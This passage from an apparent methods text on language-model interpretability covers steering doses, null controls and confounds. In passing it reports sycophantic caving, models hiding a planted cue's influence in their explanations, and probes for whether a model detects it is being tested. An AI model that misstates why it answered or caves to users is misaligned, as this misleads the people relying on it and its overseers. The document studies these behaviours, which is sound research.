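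The dose also varies across ordinary prompts, because each one gives the state a slightly different projection on $v$. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, used this variation to study how four open-weight models play 144 two-player games. In each game, a player picks one of two actions, and the incentive is how much more one action pays on average against an opponent who chooses at random. Probes could detect the sign of the incentive in all four models. They then tested whether choices followed the internal signal after accounting for the actual payoffs. Only the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model showed a reliable link. It chose the theoretically recommended action about 5 percentage points more often for each standard deviation increase in the signal. Its base version made almost the same choices but showed no such link.

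A natural slope of this kind is correlational, but it provides a benchmark for steering. If shifting the signal by one standard deviation also changes choices by about 5 points, steering is plausibly acting on variation that the model normally uses. If the same change requires a shift of 20 standard deviations, steering is more likely to be affecting choices through some other mechanism.

### Saturation and asymmetry

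The linear approximation fails at large doses, and a flat result there can be misleading. A transformer rescales the stream before each block uses it, so what the next block receives is roughly

$$\frac{h + \alpha v}{\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert} \;\to\; \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

At high doses of $v$, the block receives almost no information about the prompt, and adding more of $v$ changes very little. If the experimenter tests only these doses, the curve is flat even though the direction has a strong effect at lower doses.

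When steering is strong enough to saturate a model's answers, averaging can produce a false null result. In a hypothetical experiment on games, each game appears twice with the answer letters swapped, so the action with the higher payoff is labeled A half of the time. Without steering, the model picks that action 60% of the time. Adding one natural gap along the direction raises this to 68%, and subtracting one lowers it to 52%. The direction also has a small component that favors the letter A. At eight gaps, that component dominates, and the model always answers A when the experimenter adds the direction and always answers B when the experimenter subtracts it. Either way, it picks the action with the higher payoff in exactly half of the games. The measured difference between adding and subtracting is therefore zero, even though steering determines every answer.

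Ferraz and colleagues guarded against the letter problem by removing the answer-letter component from the incentive direction before strengthening that direction. They kept the game and prompt fixed and measured how far the preference between the two actions shifted from its baseline. The preference moved in some models but not in others. When it doesn't move, a series of small doses is needed before the result counts as evidence that the signal doesn't affect the choice.

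A symmetric intervention can also look one-sided because equal changes in log-odds don't always produce equal changes in percentages. If a model agrees 95% of the time, raising the log-odds of agreement by 2 adds about 4 points, while lowering them by 2 removes 23. Three of the six models that Kwon steered had this problem. Phi-3.5-mini already respected 93% of requests for appreciation, which left only about four of 60 replies to improve, so its rise to 96% is weak evidence of how strong the direction is in that model. Measuring a logit margin, where the style has one, avoids most of this distortion.

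### When the text breaks down

Large doses can also increase a style score by making the text incoherent. With an early version of Xu's vector at $\alpha = 2$, Gemma's explanation of how computers connect over a network became a loop of the word "imagine". The word appeared 37 to 40 times, compared with at most twice in unsteered answers. Measuring analogies by counting such words would have shown the strongest effect in the experiment, but the quality score, which also took account of fluency and relevance, fell from 3.0 to 1.4.

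The cause was the direction that makes the model output "Imagine", which accounted for about 10% of the vector's length. This component had little effect at low doses but dominated the output at high ones. Removing it and similar word directions cut the count to between 3 and 6, but at $\alpha = 3$ and above the model sometimes got stuck on other words, such as "Okay".

Dadfar's study of introspection shows how looping output can be mistaken for a steering effect. The direction came from the word "glint", which Llama 3.1 produced either while examining its own processing or while describing sunlight on a lake. The score was the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters. In the 70-billion-parameter model, adding the direction raised the score from 13.8 to 16.6 with a neutral prompt, and from 10.5 to 13.6 with a prompt stating that the model is only matching patterns. The pooled effect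 was 0.59 standard deviations. Dadfar excluded nine looping runs from the neutral comparison because repetition inflates the word count, and also reported the somewhat larger effect with those runs included.

Subtracting the direction in the 8-billion-parameter model at a strength of −3 did not suppress introspection, and the model produced fragmented text with 181 invented terms. Dadfar suggests that the direction helps integrate the model's output rather than turning introspection on or off. But the main additions in this model used a strength of only 2, and in a sweep of positive strengths, just two of five runs at 3 ended with a coherent final word. Subtraction at −3 was therefore likely to damage the text whatever the direction does. Subtractions of 0.5, 1 and 2 would be a better test, with the score calculated only on coherent answers and the number of incoherent ones reported beside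 it.

### Effects on related behavior

A direction can pass all of these checks and still be mislabeled. Lee looked for a direction that would stop models from caving, which here means dropping a correct answer when the user says, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The vector was the difference between the model's average state when it kept a correct answer and its average state when it dropped one. Lee read the model's second answer without letting it reason first.

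In Qwen3-4B, adding this vector at layer 18 with $\alpha = 8$ lowered caving from 6.1% of correct first answers to zero. Measured by caving alone, this is a complete success. But the same objection also leads the model to fix some wrong answers, and steering cut the rate of such corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. The net effect of an objection on accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,c - a\,k$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $c$ the correction rate and $k$ the caving rate. With $a$ at about 66%, as in Lee's main runs with this model, caving costs about 4.0 points and corrections gain about 4.7. After steering, caving costs nothing and corrections gain about 0.5. The intervention removed roughly as much benefit as harm, and "changes its answer when challenged" describes what the direction controls better than "caves".

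The result comes from one layer of one model, and steering at two later layers had no effect at the strengths tested. In Qwen3-8B, the direction lowered caving only from 4.8% to 3.2%, and in OLMo-2 7B it did no better than a random one. Lee found that Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers when it had 1,024 tokens to respond, compared with 12% when it had 96, but did not test whether steering would still suppress correction after full reasoning.

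Steering toward appreciation with Kwon's direction had a similar side effect: it reduced feedback even for users who had explicitly asked for blunt criticism. The share of these users who received feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in two Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon argues that the direction does not control feedback in general, because its cosine with a direction fitted to feedback was only 0.09 to 0.13. But two orthogonal directions can both control the same behavior. If the behavior's gradient lies halfway between them, each has 71% of the maximum slope. The fall in requested feedback should count for more than the cosine because it directly measures what steering does.

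The choice of related behavior can also make the test too easy. Dadfar found almost no introspective words when the steered model wrote code, a recipe or an explanation of photosynthesis, but these tasks offer few occasions for such words at any dose. A first-person diary by a fictional character would be a harder test. Xu's scores for fluency and for answering the question rose by 0.35 and 0.30 points when the analogy score rose by 0.79. They rose even more when the prompt asked for an analogy, so the judge may give higher scores to answers that contain one.

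### Scaling a component and grading the prompt

Experimenters can vary the dose without adding a vector. For a single attention unit with activity $a$, they can multiply the activity by a factor:

$$a \to \lambda a$$

A factor of 0 is zero ablation, 1 leaves the model intact, and 2 doubles the unit's contribution. For a unit suspected of controlling length, the dose-response curve plots the number of words against $\lambda$. The dose now depends on the prompt, because a unit that is inactive on a prompt stays inactive whatever the factor. As before, a change in opposite directions is weak evidence, because the slope near $\lambda = 1$ is $a$ times the sensitivity of the score to the unit. Any active unit with some influence on length will therefore increase it on one side of $\lambda = 1$ and decrease it on the other. Longer answers may also come from repetition or a failure to stop, so a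 word count needs the same coherence check as a count of analogies.

A researcher can also vary the dose through the prompt. The user can have a vague feeling that the answer is B, think it is B, or be certain of it, and the researcher measures the model's agreement and the projection on $v$ at each level. If the direction carries the effect of the user's view, agreement and projection should rise together. Subtracting the increase in projection at each level should then bring agreement back toward its baseline. Every state before the subtraction comes from a real prompt, which avoids the largest problem with strong steering.

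The ranking of prompts by strength needs its own check, because a prompt that looks stronger to the researcher may not have a stronger effect on the model. In Kwon's experiment, an explicit instruction raised the share of replies without unrequested feedback from 65% to 93%, but a vague instruction to consider what the person is looking for lowered it to 45%.

Graded prompts also provide a comparison for the size of a steering effect. In Dadfar's 70-billion-parameter model, switching from the neutral prompt to the one that denied any inner life changed the amount of introspective vocabulary by 1.17 standard deviations, about twice the effect of steering. Only a mediation test could show whether the prompt acts through the steered direction at all.

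## Control interventions that rule out a generic disturbance

Any edit to a network's activations disturbs the network, and that alone can change how a model answers, as Kwon's random directions did. To find out how much of an effect comes from the disturbance, researchers use a matched null, a control intervention that they build and apply like the real one but without the information the claim is about.

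Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, a single-author preprint, bases causal claims on a difference:

$$\text{excess} = \Delta(\text{real intervention}) - \Delta(\text{matched null})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the measured behavior. If steering along a direction raises agreement by 20 points and the null raises it by 15, only the 5-point difference is evidence about that direction. The preprint calls this difference specificity, but it is not the ratio from the first section.

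### Five nulls and the rivals they exclude

| Null | Construction | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Draw every entry at random, then rescale | Any push of this length changes the style |
| Covariance-matched direction | Draw from a distribution with the covariance of real activations | Any push along the axes where activations vary most changes the style |
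| Shuffled-label direction | Scramble the labels and repeat the whole fitting procedure | The fitting procedure yields an effective direction whatever the labels mean |
| Random heads from the same layers | Ablate or patch the same number of other heads | Any heads at this depth matter this much |
| Untrained network | Randomize the weights and repeat the whole analysis | The method gives this result even without a learned mechanism |

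A random direction is the weakest control because it is nearly orthogonal to everything the model uses and lies mostly along axes where real activations barely vary. Matching the random direction to the covariance of real activations fixes the second problem. A direction computed from shuffled labels is usually an even stricter control, because it comes from the same prompts and the same calculation as the real one. Aamir and Bin Adil used shuffled labels to test a probe's score, but here the researcher also steers with the shuffled-label direction or removes it.

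For a claim about attention heads, the comparison heads should come from the same layers, because a late head writes close to the output and may change the logits whatever its role. A claim about one head doesn't need random sampling. If its layer has 32 heads, the experimenter can ablate each of the other 31 and see where the candidate ranks. A stricter version also matches the heads' general importance, as Gong and colleagues did by removing other sets of heads whose removal caused similar damage.

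### Reporting a band

A single random draw gives one possible value of the null effect and no information about how much that value varies. With $B$ draws, researchers can calculate how unusual the real effect is:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null effects at least as large as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

With $B$ random draws, the smallest possible $p$-value is $1/(B+1)$, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. This minimum is 0.5 for one draw and 0.048 for 20. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of concept steering, uses five random directions for its baseline, so its $p$-values cannot fall below about 0.17.

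Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how widely null effects can vary. They steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 with an anti-sycophancy direction, computed as a difference of means over paired examples, and scored the change in a logit margin on 128 items. They first ran 100 draws from each of three kinds of null. With so few draws, the smallest possible $p$ after correction for three tests was 0.030, above the 0.01 threshold they had set, so they used 320 draws of each kind in the main experiment.

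The team also changed how they matched the dose. Two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, so they adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount:

$$\kappa = \text{average over unrelated prompts of } \text{KL}(p_{\text{intact}} \,\|\, p_{\text{steered}})$$

Every direction had a $\kappa$ between 0.09 and 0.11. Under this rule, directions that disrupt unrelated text more get smaller doses. The real direction raised the margin by 4.23.

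| Null | 95th percentile of its effects | Draws above 4.23 | Standard deviation of its cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Random direction within the eight main axes of activation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 |
| Same calculation with scrambled signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 |

The random directions raised the margin by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real direction's effect. A random direction is as likely as its exact opposite, so any part of the effect that reverses with the sign cancels out of this average. Subtracting the real direction lowered the margin by 3.90, so nearly all of its effect reversed.

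The scrambled-sign results show that relying on a single draw is risky. Null directions that pointed strongly away from the real direction changed the margin by −3.4 on average, while four scrambled directions had a larger effect than the real one. A researcher who tested only one scrambled direction could have reported an excess above 7 or below zero.

A useful report gives the number of null directions drawn, the average and the 5th and 95th percentiles of their effects, and how many matched or exceeded the real effect. On a dose-response plot, the percentiles at each dose form a band, and the real curve should fall outside it at doses where the text is still coherent. A confidence interval calculated over prompts can't replace this band, because it shows how the result might change with other prompts but not with other null directions.

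### When a scrambled direction resembles the real one

The anti-sycophancy direction failed the team's preset test against sign-scrambled directions, with a corrected $p$ of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01. The team made each scrambled direction by taking the difference $d_i$ between the two activations in each pair, flipping its sign at random, averaging the results and rescaling the average. About a quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The four that beat the real direction had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close copies of the direction they were meant to test.

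This happens when the differences all lie roughly along one line. Flipping signs makes them partly cancel, but what is left still points along that line, in one direction or the other. The labels had made the differences add up, which shows in the length of the average, and rescaling discards that length. Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the spread of the cosines:

$$A = \frac{\text{root mean square of } d_i \cdot u}{\text{root mean square of } \lVert d_i \rVert}$$

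where $u$ is the real direction scaled to length one. $A$ was 0.61 here, close to the measured spread of 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them does not fix the problem. In 21 combinations of model, behavior and layer from two related Qwen series, the spread was always at least 0.44. Lee found the same kind of resemblance among directions with shuffled labels.

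The team made this measurement after seeing the main result and left the failed verdict in place. That failure is weak evidence against the direction because the nulls it lost to were near-copies of it, though beating them would have been strong evidence in its favor. It is possible to pass the procedure, as a separate experiment with 999 draws per null showed. In that experiment, a direction for continuing English text in French beat all three kinds of null in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

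A direction that beats a shuffled-label null may still represent something other than the style, because shuffling the labels removes the style together with everything that varies with it. In the examples used to derive the anti-sycophancy direction, the preferred answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so a direction for saying "No" could have passed the same tests. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that an intervention can appear to repair the model's reasoning when it only changes how often the model gives each label.

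### The same analysis on an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for testing many places at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends an equivalent check for neural networks, which is to run the interpretability method on a network with randomized weights and see whether it still finds something.

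The paper did this for three probing tasks, each with 100 randomized networks. Probes on every layer of BERT did better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the randomized networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. In the third task, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The word embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation, and they still explained 38% after passing through random layers. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than that, so training had added some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

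This null matters for response styles because many cues are visible in the user's words. For instance, a probe on an untrained network could detect a user's confidence from the word "definitely". The null is less useful for interventions on written answers, since an untrained network writes noise and has no rate of agreement for the intervention to change. The paper also suggests a partly trained checkpoint as a null, which may produce readable text.

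### A planted cue and three kinds of evidence

Eftekharizadeh's experiments apply several of these controls to a planted cause. A sentence before each multiple-choice question claimed that a domain expert had concluded a particular wrong option was correct. Across 2,116 questions, this cue made Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain the answer, the models attributed it to the expert in at most 6.4% of cases. The experiments test whether the computation that produces the explanation uses the cue anyway.

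The preprint pairs each of three common signs of causal use with a control. The prompt kept the answer fixed at the cued option and ended with "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The score measured how far an intervention moved the next-token probabilities toward those from a prompt whose cue named a different wrong option. A score of 1 means the intervention had as much effect as changing the cue.

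| Sign | Favorable result | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: a few components carry most of the effect | The top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much as a random set | Random components of the same layer and kind, on other questions | The ratio fell to 1.85, below the preset minimum of 2 |
| Transport: activations copied from the answering run change the explaining run | A score of 0.194 | Copy from a run whose cue named another option | A score of 0.189 |
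| Recoverability: a direction predicts which option the cue named | The direction explained 94 to 97% of the variation on new questions | Shuffled-label and covariance-matched directions | None of the three models met the criterion |

For transport, the control splits the effect into a generic part and a part that depends on the cue:

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{X'} + \Delta_X}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}$$

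$\Delta_X$ is the score when the copied activations come from a donor run with the original cue, and $\Delta_{X'}$ is the score when the donor run's cue names the other option. The two scores in the table are almost equal, so the effect was generic. It came from misaligned token positions. After Eftekharizadeh corrected the alignment, the two kinds of donor differed by only −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022. A sham cue recommending an option that did not exist produced a generic effect of −0.053 and almost no cue-specific effect.

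The recoverability test came closest to a positive result in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing the recovered direction at the last token of the question prompt gave a score of 0.0028, the largest effect of any cue direction in the study. Covariance-matched directions scored lower in all three runs, between −0.0010 and −0.0003. But directions fitted to scrambled labels scored 0.0017 to 0.0022, or 61 to 76% of the real effect. The preset criterion required the upper confidence limit on that share to stay below 50%, so the result failed. With only the covariance-matched control, it would have looked like good evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

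The scrambled directions don't account for the whole effect, and the real direction's effect was larger than theirs by a statistically clear margin in two of the three runs. Three runs are too few to form a null band. Similarity between the scrambled and real directions could matter more here than in steering, because removing a direction has the same effect as removing its opposite. A scrambled direction whose cosine with the real one is −0.9 would therefore act much like it. Reporting the cosines would help show whether this happened.

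The largest effect was 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. The cue's words remained in the prompt, so the model could still use them directly at later positions. This is one reason to accept Eftekharizadeh's rule that a failed control means "not established", not "absent". The cue might also affect the explanation through another direction, a nonlinear code or components that the study did not test.

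### Checking how large each edit was

Giving every direction a length of one does not make the edits equal. Removing a unit direction $v$ from a state $h$ changes the state by

$$m = |h \cdot v|$$

If the state's projection is 5 on the real direction and 1 on the null direction, removing the real direction changes the state five times as much. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of each intervention's edit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical scrambled-label edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real one, so edit size doesn't explain why the scrambled directions did so well. The covariance-matched edits were about 1.9 times as large as the real one, which makes that comparison harder to interpret.

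The same audit weakens the study's only pass, which came from a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, where the cue moved answers by only 29.7 points. Eftekharizadeh replaced the projection on the recovered direction with its value from the run with the other cue. The resulting score of 0.00047 met the preset criterion against both nulls in all three runs. However, the real edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled-label edit and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched one. The scrambled-label directions produced 16 to 23% of the real effect. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equal edits would raise that share to between 42 and 65%, a range that spans the 50% limit. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass but does not treat it as clean causal evidence.

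### Comparing steering vectors with concept features

A steering vector can outperform every null control in behavioral tests without encoding the concept it is named after. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) proposes structural specificity testing, which decomposes the vector into sparse autoencoder features and checks whether the feature for the named concept appears more often than a null baseline predicts.

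Shukla ran the test on 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer beat chance after correction for multiple tests. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behavior the most but were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts. Some vectors computed without gradient descent aligned with features, but mostly with ones for formatting and syntax.

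These results are good evidence that a large behavioral effect doesn't show that a vector's label is correct. They are weaker evidence that the vectors fail to encode their concepts, because the autoencoder's features may match those concepts poorly, as the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues suggests.

### Choosing the site and strength in advance

Comparing an intervention with a null is fair only if both are tried the same number of times. Suppose a direction has no special effect, and a researcher tries it at 28 layers and reports the best result. If the layers were independent, the chance of beating the null's 95th percentile at least once would be $1 - 0.95^{28}$, or 76%, instead of 5%. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the true figure is lower, but trying several strengths raises it again. The researcher can fix the layer and strength before seeing any outcomes, or run the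 same search on every null draw and compare the best results.

Luo and colleagues set the intervention strength using only the unrelated prompts, so the sycophancy score could not influence it. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets, chose the layer on the first, checked the procedure on the second and analyzed the third once. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the cue direction scored 0.0018 on the second set, with an interval that excluded zero. On the third set it scored −0.0006 and the interval included zero, so relying on the second set alone would have been misleading.

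A layer fixed in advance may also be the wrong one. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, which was layer 2 or 3 in every model. Layers this close to the input still encode the cue almost literally, and the model may use it in much later layers. Choosing a layer arbitrarily is risky too. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an apparent trend with model size arose from combining raw steering units, a first-token score and a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through each network. Searching for an effective layer on one set of prompts and testing it once on another avoids both problems, provided the nulls get the same search.

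## Separating the style from what varies with it

A direction can outperform every null baseline and still be mislabeled. For example, a researcher might label a direction "disagreeing" when it only produces the word "No". To distinguish a style from what accompanies it, a researcher needs answers in which one appears without the other.

A property that varies with the style and could explain the result in its place is called a confound. For a component that supposedly controls agreement, the likely confounds are these:

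| Confound | Why it varies with agreement | A comparison that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Agreeing takes fewer words than objecting and giving reasons | Long and short answers of both kinds |
| Prompt template | One template produces most of the agreeing answers | Both kinds of answer to the same template |
| First word | Agreeing answers start with "Yes" | Questions like "Am I wrong?", where "No" expresses agreement |
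| Topic | The model agrees about tastes and disagrees about facts | Both sides of the same topic |
| Correctness | The researcher collected only mistaken users | Users who are right |
| General agreement | Deferring to a user and confirming a true statement both end in "yes" | The same intervention on true statements |

### Matching, stratifying and adjusting

Matched pairs remove a confound before the experiment starts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built datasets of up to a million examples from pairs that share every word except the ones that decide the label. For example, one pair matches the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with a false one that names the Marine Corps instead. The two statements in a pair have the same topic and format, and nearly the same length. A word that keeps appearing on one side can still predict the label,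 so for their pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they tracked such words and had later pairs use them on the other side.

Their sycophancy pairs are matched on almost everything, but the style is still tied to correctness. In both halves of a pair, a user states a claim and the assistant agrees, and each half is labeled by whether the claim is false. Since the assistant always agrees, a probe can score well just by detecting false statements. The pairs are acceptable for their intended use, predicting how accurate a monitoring probe will be, but they could not support a claim about an agreement heuristic.

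A direction derived from pairs of prompts could track anything that differs within the pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives a direction from 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic, which differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. Because of this matching, the direction is unlikely to track length, but it could still track words such as "benchmark".

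Stratification works on answers that already exist. The researcher sorts them into bands by the confound, compares the styles within each band, and averages the differences:

$$\text{adjusted difference} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\left(\bar a_s^{\text{ agree}} - \bar a_s^{\text{ disagree}}\right)$$

Here $\bar a_s$ is the component's average activity in band $s$, which holds $n_s$ of the $n$ answers. Suppose the activity is 5 on every long answer and 1 on every short one, whatever the style. If 80% of agreeing answers are short and 80% of disagreeing answers are long, the averages are 1.8 and 4.2, which looks like a strong response to disagreement. The difference within each band is zero. A band that contains answers in only one style provides no comparison, and if every band has this problem, stratification leaves nothing to analyze.

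Regression adjustment estimates both effects at once:

$$a_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{style}_i + \beta_2\,\text{length}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the difference between the styles at equal length, provided that length has a straight-line effect. Its variance grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between style and length. This factor is 1.3 when $r$ is 0.5, about 10 when $r$ is 0.95, and about 50 when $r$ is 0.99. A researcher facing a correlation of 0.95 therefore needs about ten times as many answers for the same precision. The estimate then depends on the few answers that break the pattern, and the straight-line assumption fills in for combinations that hardly occur. If two variables coincide completely, no number of answers can separate them.

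Adjusting for length by subtracting everything it predicts can also remove some of the style under study. Declining to answer usually takes more words than answering, so length is partly a result of the style.

### Filling the missing cells

Alternatively, the researcher can produce the missing combinations with a crossed design, in which every value of one property occurs with every value of the other. To separate agreement from length, the researcher asks the same questions with instructions to answer either in one sentence or in detail, and collects agreeing and disagreeing answers under both instructions. The activity of a component for agreement should then differ between agreeing and disagreeing answers at either length, while the activity of a component for length should differ between long and short answers in either style.

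*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses a crossed design to study probes that supposedly detect whether a model is being tested. Test prompts are usually multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and ordinary requests are usually conversational, so a probe can succeed by detecting the format. The ordinary requests were also shorter, with a median of 113 characters against 248 for the test prompts. Devbunova matched the lengths by drawing equal numbers of prompts from each of 30 length bands, then had another model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as a test.

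| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual dialogue from a test set | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe's output tracked the format of the requests almost perfectly. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on that output, so the probe was detecting the template rather than formality.

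Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups learned the difference between testing and ordinary use, but it may have learned to detect where the text came from. Both groups of user requests came from one collection of chat logs, while the test prompts came from other datasets, so a probe that detected only the source would get the same scores. The crossed design does not rule this out because it separates only the factors that the researcher chose to cross.

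The label-swap run described earlier applies the same idea to patching, because it changes the answer letter without adding a user's view. But the user never names the correct option in any of Chen and colleagues' three main runs, so we can't tell from those runs whether the early heads respond to any stated view or only to one that conflicts with the model's answer.

### An audit of "bias heads"

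Confounds are especially hard to remove when researchers sort a model's own answers by style and look for attention heads that differ between the groups. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women." They prompted the models either to answer directly or to think step by step. A judge model labeled an answer fair if the tested model declined to choose a group and unfair if it picked one, so the label reflects response style as much as attitude.

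They then scored each head $h$ by how strongly its output pointed toward the answer:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max\left(0,\; o_{h,r}\cdot \bar v\right)^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of token positions in the answer, $o_{h,r}$ is the head's output at position $r$, and $\bar v$ is a reference vector computed from the answer's first few tokens. They used the term "bias heads" for heads that scored high on unfair answers but not on fair ones, and set the output of those heads to zero. On direct, single-turn questions, the share of unfair answers fell from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zeroing a random set of heads raised Llama's share to 68.1%.

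The comparison sorts answers by label, and each prompt mostly produces one label, so the fair and unfair answers may not match in content as the paper claims, even though every question appears with both prompts. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) reproduced the procedure on Qwen and found that 48 of the 57 unfair answers came from the direct prompt and 31 of the 43 fair ones came from the step-by-step prompt. Unfair answers averaged 34.5 tokens and fair ones 104.8. Any head that responds to the prompt or to length could therefore look like a bias head.

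Alam's audit, a single-author preprint, covers the same two models. To test the length explanation, Alam used the same scores to compute a second map of the heads, comparing long answers with short ones and ignoring the fairness labels. The length map's correlation with the fairness map was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so heads that scored high on unfair answers tended to score low on long ones. In Qwen, nine of the ten top bias heads were also among the ten most suppressed in long answers.

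Further correlational checks agreed. Each map was stable when computed from separate halves of the data, so noise wasn't responsible. Scoring only the first 12 tokens of every answer barely weakened the relationship, once Alam allowed for the answers this excluded. The prompts also gave the model a persona that encouraged it to choose, and with a milder persona and direct answers only, the correlation was −0.970. (The paper says that weakening the persona strengthens the link. That holds for direct answers, but across both prompts the correlation went from −0.950 to −0.828.)

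Alam then separated label from length by asking the same 60 questions with two new prompts. One requested a choice with a detailed explanation, and the other requested one short sentence. These prompts produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the original data lacked. Alam kept the ten bias heads fixed and predicted in advance that their scores would follow length.

| Prompt | Unfair answers | Fair answers | Score's correlation with length | Score's correlation with the unfair label |
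|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48 | 12 | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step by step | 9 | 31 | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 47 | 13 | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | 47 | 13 | −0.025 | 0.725 |

When all four prompts are pooled, score and length have a correlation of −0.758, as the length explanation predicts. Within individual prompts, the relationship is strong in one, weak in two and reversed in the fourth. Among the one-sentence answers, length explains 1% of the variance in the score. Alam reports that the prediction failed and rejects the length explanation.

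The paper overstates the one-sentence condition by calling it decisive. Those answers averaged 10 tokens, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so they can't show what happens between 10 tokens and several hundred. They do show that the score still follows the label when length hardly varies. The comparison across prompts covers a wider range of lengths, and a head that simply tracked length would not produce its results. After adjustment, the score was high for the one-sentence prompt and the step-by-step prompt (about 384 tokens on average) but low for the detailed prompt (about 165).

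Which of the four prompts the model received explained 64% of the variance in the score, while length and the label together explained 52%. It is unclear which feature of the prompts matters, because their wording, the position of the instruction and the format of the answer changed together.

Even within one prompt, the label could not be isolated. The reported figures imply these counts for the one-sentence answers:

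| | Names a social group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no properties, is

$$\phi = \frac{47 \times 12 - 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{47 \times 13 \times 48 \times 12}} = 0.95$$

Every unfair answer contains a group word, partly because the labeling rule counts an answer as unfair only if it names a group. Only one fair answer names a group, since short refusals such as "Leadership quality isn't defined by race" seldom do. A regression that includes both the label and the group word has to separate them using that one answer. As expected, the two are interchangeable as predictors. Length and the group word explain 53.4% of the variance, length and the label explain 55.0%, and all three explain 55.8%. The heads might respond to choosing a group, or only to writing a word like "women".

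More questions of the same kind would not solve this problem, because the rule keeps one cell empty. Alam suggests scoring the probabilities of fixed candidate answers, comparing answers of similar length, or using the same prompt for both labels. Using the same prompt would remove the effect of the prompt but not the overlap with group words, which Alam found within a single prompt. Filling the missing cells would require refusals that name both groups ("neither men nor women") and choices that name neither, such as picking option A.

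### What zeroing the bias heads did

The original description does not specify how to compute the reference vector, so Alam selected heads under two interpretations and zeroed them on 80 new questions. This did not reduce the share of unfair answers in any of three cases: in Qwen, it went from 76.2% to 77.5% under one interpretation and to 87.3% under the other, and in Llama, it went from 70.8% to 79.5% under one interpretation.

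The other Llama intervention appeared to reduce it by 12.7 points, to 58.2%. But 25 of its 80 answers were too unclear to classify, so Alam excluded the result. The 58.2% already left out those 25 answers, so removing broken text did not prevent the apparent improvement. Perhaps the broken answers would mostly have been unfair, or mildly damaged text may have been classified as declining to choose. On an earlier set of 100 questions, zeroing one random set of heads seemed to turn 19 answers from unfair to fair, but 14 of those were damaged, with errors such as "in in tech".

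Results for random heads also varied widely, which a single control would not reveal. Alam drew ten random sets of heads per model from the same layers as the bias heads and discarded those that broke too many answers. The remaining sets produced unfairness rates from 64.1% to 100% in Qwen and from 60.3% to 88.6% in Llama. Han and colleagues reported one random set, and its result could have fallen anywhere in such a range.

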